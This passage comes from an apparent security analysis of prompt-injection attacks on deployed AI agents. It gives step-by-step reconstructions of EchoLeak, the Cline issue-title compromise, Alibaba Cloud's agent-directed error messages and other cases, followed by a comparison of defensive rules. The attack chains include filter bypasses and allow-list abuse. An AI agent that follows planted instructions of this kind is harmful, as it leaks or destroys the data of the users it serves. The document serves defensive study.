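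This is much better evidence than a test on a fixed list of attacks, because an attacker who controls the model gains little from writing a cleverer message for it to read. The familiar drawback is that agents complete 33% to 44% fewer tasks, depending on the model.

An attacker who can't get past the rules may still be able to get hostile data labeled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems normally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can try to trick the user into pasting hostile text into a request. Flowsh's settings for Terminal-Bench have a similar weakness because they label downloads from package repositories as trusted. In the acme-compare attack, Flowsh would flag the installation because the agent had already read an untrusted paper. If the user had instead asked for the same package by name at the start of a new session, the agent would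 have read nothing untrusted, and Flowsh would install the package without requiring approval. The SolarWinds attack exploited the same kind of trust in a source.

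## Attacks reported on AI agents in use

Experiments measure how often attacks work on agents that researchers have set up for testing. Since 2025, researchers and vendors have also reported flaws in agents that people use every day, and a few real attacks on them. These reports offer another way to check whether an agent's main danger lies in what it reads or what it sends.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which needed only one email to the employee:

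1. The email read like ordinary business writing, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
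4. The employee's chat window tried to load the image, which sent out the address and the secrets in it.

The chat window could load images only from approved domains, which should have blocked the last step. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The attacker routed the image request through that service, which passed the secrets to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

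Microsoft had no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft still rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak worked without a click, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that put the stolen data in a link the user had to click.

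### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about 5 million installs. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, running on Claude, to answer problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with an account could file a report. The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run any command. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how a single report could compromise Cline itself:

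1. The title tells the agent that it needs a helper tool. The agent installs the tool, which runs the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older entries to make room.
3. The code puts altered files where the deleted ones were.
4. That night, the job that builds Cline's test version loads the altered files, which steal the tokens that Cline uses to publish new versions.
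5. The attacker publishes a hostile version under Cline's name.

Khan tried the first step on a private copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted code every time. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Someone else had apparently already found it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the real attack to a problem report from late January whose title contained planted instructions.

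Cline removed the agent on the day Khan published. Two days later, Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its tokens and found no unauthorised releases, but it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, the attacker used the token that still worked to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. About 4,000 people downloaded it in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

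The attack is hard to classify as one kind of harm because the agent altered a cache, the alteration led to a theft, and the theft let the attacker alter a program on other people's computers.

### The latest case, and some others

In the most recent case, the planted text came from a company that the user was paying. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages written for AI agents. The messages contained requests for the computer's login name and IP address, and the agent's model and instructions. Alibaba Cloud said it had been trying to identify automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts.

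The developer who found the messages sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent did so. The developer checked that the reply carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. Like the signature on a software update, the certificate showed where the text came from, but not whether it was safe to follow.

In July 2025, Amazon released a coding assistant that contained an attacker's instructions. An access token with too many permissions let the attacker add code to the assistant, and an official release then included it, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The code told the assistant to delete data from customers' computers, according to McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. A syntax error kept it from running. The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according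 to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

Coding agents such as Codex treat a file called AGENTS.md as standing instructions for the folder they work in. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. It led an agent to try to install a known malicious package, but Forever Security's software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got into the folder, but the company showed that a website can save such a file there without asking the user. Forever Security sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in making them look common.

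Researchers demonstrated the remaining cases without attacking anyone:

- **ShadowLeak.** An email with hidden text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's inbox and visit a web address that contained it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's own monitoring could miss it.
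- **GitHub connector.** A public problem report could lead an agent to copy private data into a proposed code change, as Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes.
- **Claude for Chrome.** Any other browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the agent's built-in tasks, and so make it read the user's mail, documents and calendar (Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, gives the details).
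- **Claude Code.** A code project with no malicious code in it led the agent to run a command hidden in a DNS record, part of the internet's address book. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports that this opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the computer.
- **Amazon Q and Kiro.** A hostile file could lead these coding tools to run commands without the user's confirmation, as AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges.
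- **Plugin4Shell.** Four major coding agents requested a reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it, according to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*.

| Case | How the hostile content came in | What the agent did, or could be made to do | Harm | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Put internal data in an image address | Theft | Researchers |
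| ShadowLeak | Email | Visited an address containing inbox data | Theft | Researchers |
| GitHub connector | Public problem report | Copied private data into a proposed change | Theft | Researchers |
| Claude for Chrome | Forged click | Read mail, documents and calendar | Exposure of private data, a step towards theft | Researchers |
| Alibaba Cloud | Error message | Send details of the computer and task | Attempted collection of private data | The cloud provider |
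| Claude Code | Code project and DNS record | Opened a remote connection | Theft, alteration or destruction | Researchers |
| Amazon Q and Kiro | File | Ran commands without confirmation | Theft, alteration or destruction | Researchers |
| Plugin4Shell | Plugin | Ran substituted code | Theft, alteration or destruction | Researchers |
| AGENTS.md file | Downloads folder | Tried to install a malicious package | Attempted alteration, possibly followed by theft | Unknown attacker |
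| Cline | Title of a problem report | Installed code that altered a shared cache | Alteration, theft, then more alteration | Unknown attacker |
| Amazon Q extension | Official update | Delete data | Attempted destruction | Unknown attacker |

The three unknown attackers all tried to make an agent install or delete something, while every attack that only stole data was a researcher's demonstration. Three attacks are far too few to establish a trend.

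### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into stealing data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and vendors have usually removed the way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends the trifecta for thinking about agent risk.

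Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions, or some equally reliable check.

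The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let U mean that the agent reads untrusted content, D that it can access private data, and S that it can send data out. Let Y mean that it can access sensitive systems, and W that it can change things. The two dangerous combinations are

lethal trifecta: U and D and S

Rule of Two: U and (D or Y) and (S or W).

Any agent with the lethal trifecta also breaks the Rule of Two, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a coding agent reads strangers' bug reports (U), has access to private code (D) and can delete files (W), but has no network connection and so lacks S. It passes Willison's test because it can't send the code to an attacker, but fails Meta's because a planted instruction could make it delete the code.

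Willison's rule is about data theft, and it still holds for this agent. But an agent that can't leak data can still do harm. A buyer might similarly misunderstand an inward diode, which stops data from leaving but doesn't make incoming data safe.

### What each rule would have stopped

The next table applies three protections to the cases. A full outbound block stops the agent, and any program it starts, from sending anything except messages to its own model. An allow-list also lets the agent contact the services it needs for its work. The last column assumes that the agent follows the Rule of Two and that the person approving its actions refuses the harmful ones.

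| Case | Full outbound block | Allow-list | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Stops it | Failed in practice | Stops it |
| ShadowLeak | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| GitHub connector | Stops it | Fails, because the data leaves through GitHub | Stops it |
| Claude for Chrome | Unclear | Unclear | Only if other extensions count as untrusted |
| Alibaba Cloud | Stops it, along with the cloud tool | Depends on where the data would go | Only if the provider's replies count as untrusted |
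| Claude Code | Stops it | Stops the remote connection | Only if the project counts as untrusted |
| Amazon Q and Kiro | Stops theft, not local damage | May stop theft, not local damage | Stops it |
| Plugin4Shell | Stops theft, not local damage | May stop theft, not local damage | Only if plugins count as untrusted |
| AGENTS.md file | Stops the download | Fails if it permits the package site | Only if the downloads folder counts as untrusted |
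| Cline | Stops the download | Fails, because the package can be on GitHub | Only if the cache counts as a sensitive system |
| Amazon Q extension | Fails | Fails | Only if official updates count as untrusted |

The full block stops seven of the 11 cases outright. In three of the seven (Claude Code, the AGENTS.md file and Cline), the attacker wanted to run code on the computer, and the block works because the agent first has to request the code or connect to the attacker. An attacker can avoid that step by putting the harmful command in the planted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found web pages with commands to erase a computer's files or delete a database's tables, which an agent could carry out without sending anything.

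A full block is also impractical for many agents. A coding agent usually needs to download packages, and a research agent needs to read new pages. An allow-list is more realistic, but it clearly stops only ShadowLeak and the Claude Code attack. EchoLeak shows how one badly chosen entry can defeat the whole list. In the GitHub case, the data left through the service the agent had to use.

The Rule of Two clearly stops four cases. Whether it stops the other seven depends on what the designer regards as untrusted or sensitive. The Amazon Q extension would probably have satisfied the rule, since few people treat a vendor's official update as untrusted. SolarWinds' customers likewise trusted its updates.

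According to Khan, Cline's agent had restricted access to GitHub, and the only secret directly exposed was the key used to pay for its use of Claude. But the agent could write to a cache that the release process trusted, which made the cache sensitive even though it held no secrets. A designer could have missed this and concluded that the agent had access to nothing sensitive. The agent would then have appeared to have only two of the three properties in Meta's rule, untrusted input and the power to change things. The diagram that accompanies the rule labels any two of the properties "Safe", as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it.

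Meta states the rule more carefully in the text than in the diagram. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. It also excludes what it calls lower-consequence results, such as false information in an answer. A false answer can still be serious if someone acts on it, as with the bad advice that led to the invoice leak.

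### Whether theft deserves more attention

In June 2025, Willison listed 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM, in which researchers had shown that attackers could make the product send them private data. No public list of agents that researchers have tricked into deleting files is as long, which is some evidence for worrying more about what agents send. However, Willison was collecting examples of theft, so his list shows that theft is a common flaw but not that it is more common than sabotage.

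Theft is also harder to undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back what a thief has already read. An agent with broad access can also leak far more than its user would put in one message. Copilot could search everything the employee was allowed to read, so one email put years of correspondence at risk. For an assistant that reads widely but can only write answers, the outbound link is probably the greater danger.

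Cline's agent, by contrast, had almost no secrets to leak, and the damage came from what it could change. The attacker still needed stolen tokens to reach Cline's users. The nightly build leaked those tokens after the agent had finished, so better protection for secrets in that build would have limited the harm.

Counts of planted instructions on the web are weak evidence of the danger to somebody's private agent, because they mostly reflect a dispute over data collection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined 1.2 billion web addresses, along with results from two search services, and found 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems and 13 tried to steal data. But 8,469 of the disruptive ones only tried to make a model produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. Many others came from website owners who wanted to keep AI companies from copying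 their pages.

Google scanned similar public pages and found a small number of attempted thefts and several attempts to delete all the files on a user's computer. Most looked like pranks or experiments. Google found few signs that thieves had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025, although malicious instructions of all kinds increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing tools for planting malicious instructions.

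Neither scan covers private email, the route that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used. Both also count instructions without measuring harm, and one successful theft from a bank could do more harm than thousands of requests for random numbers.

### What incident reports leave out

Researchers choose which flaws to look for and which to publish. Data theft is easier to demonstrate and to score in experiments than subtle tampering, so it probably looks like a larger share of the problem than it is.

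Reports of real attacks have a different bias, because some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Cline's altered package was public, so anyone could compare it with the previous version. A ShadowLeak theft might leave no trace on the victim's network, so if somebody had used that flaw before OpenAI fixed it, the victims might still not know. Real thefts may therefore be under-reported, even though demonstrations of theft are over-represented.

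Companies that do discover an attack may say little about it or say something incorrect. McLaughlin criticises AWS in a headline for disclosing the Amazon Q attack slowly, and Cline gave Khan its mistaken assurance six days before the hostile release. Evidence from a single user is also hard to confirm. One other person tried to reproduce the Alibaba Cloud messages and failed.

Nobody publishes a count of agents in use, sorted by what they can read, change and send. This is the largest gap, because incidents can't be turned into rates without one. Suppose the public learned of ten thefts from a million email assistants and five cases of sabotage among 10,000 coding agents. Theft would appear in the news twice as often, but the rate of sabotage per coding agent would be 50 times the rate of theft per email assistant.
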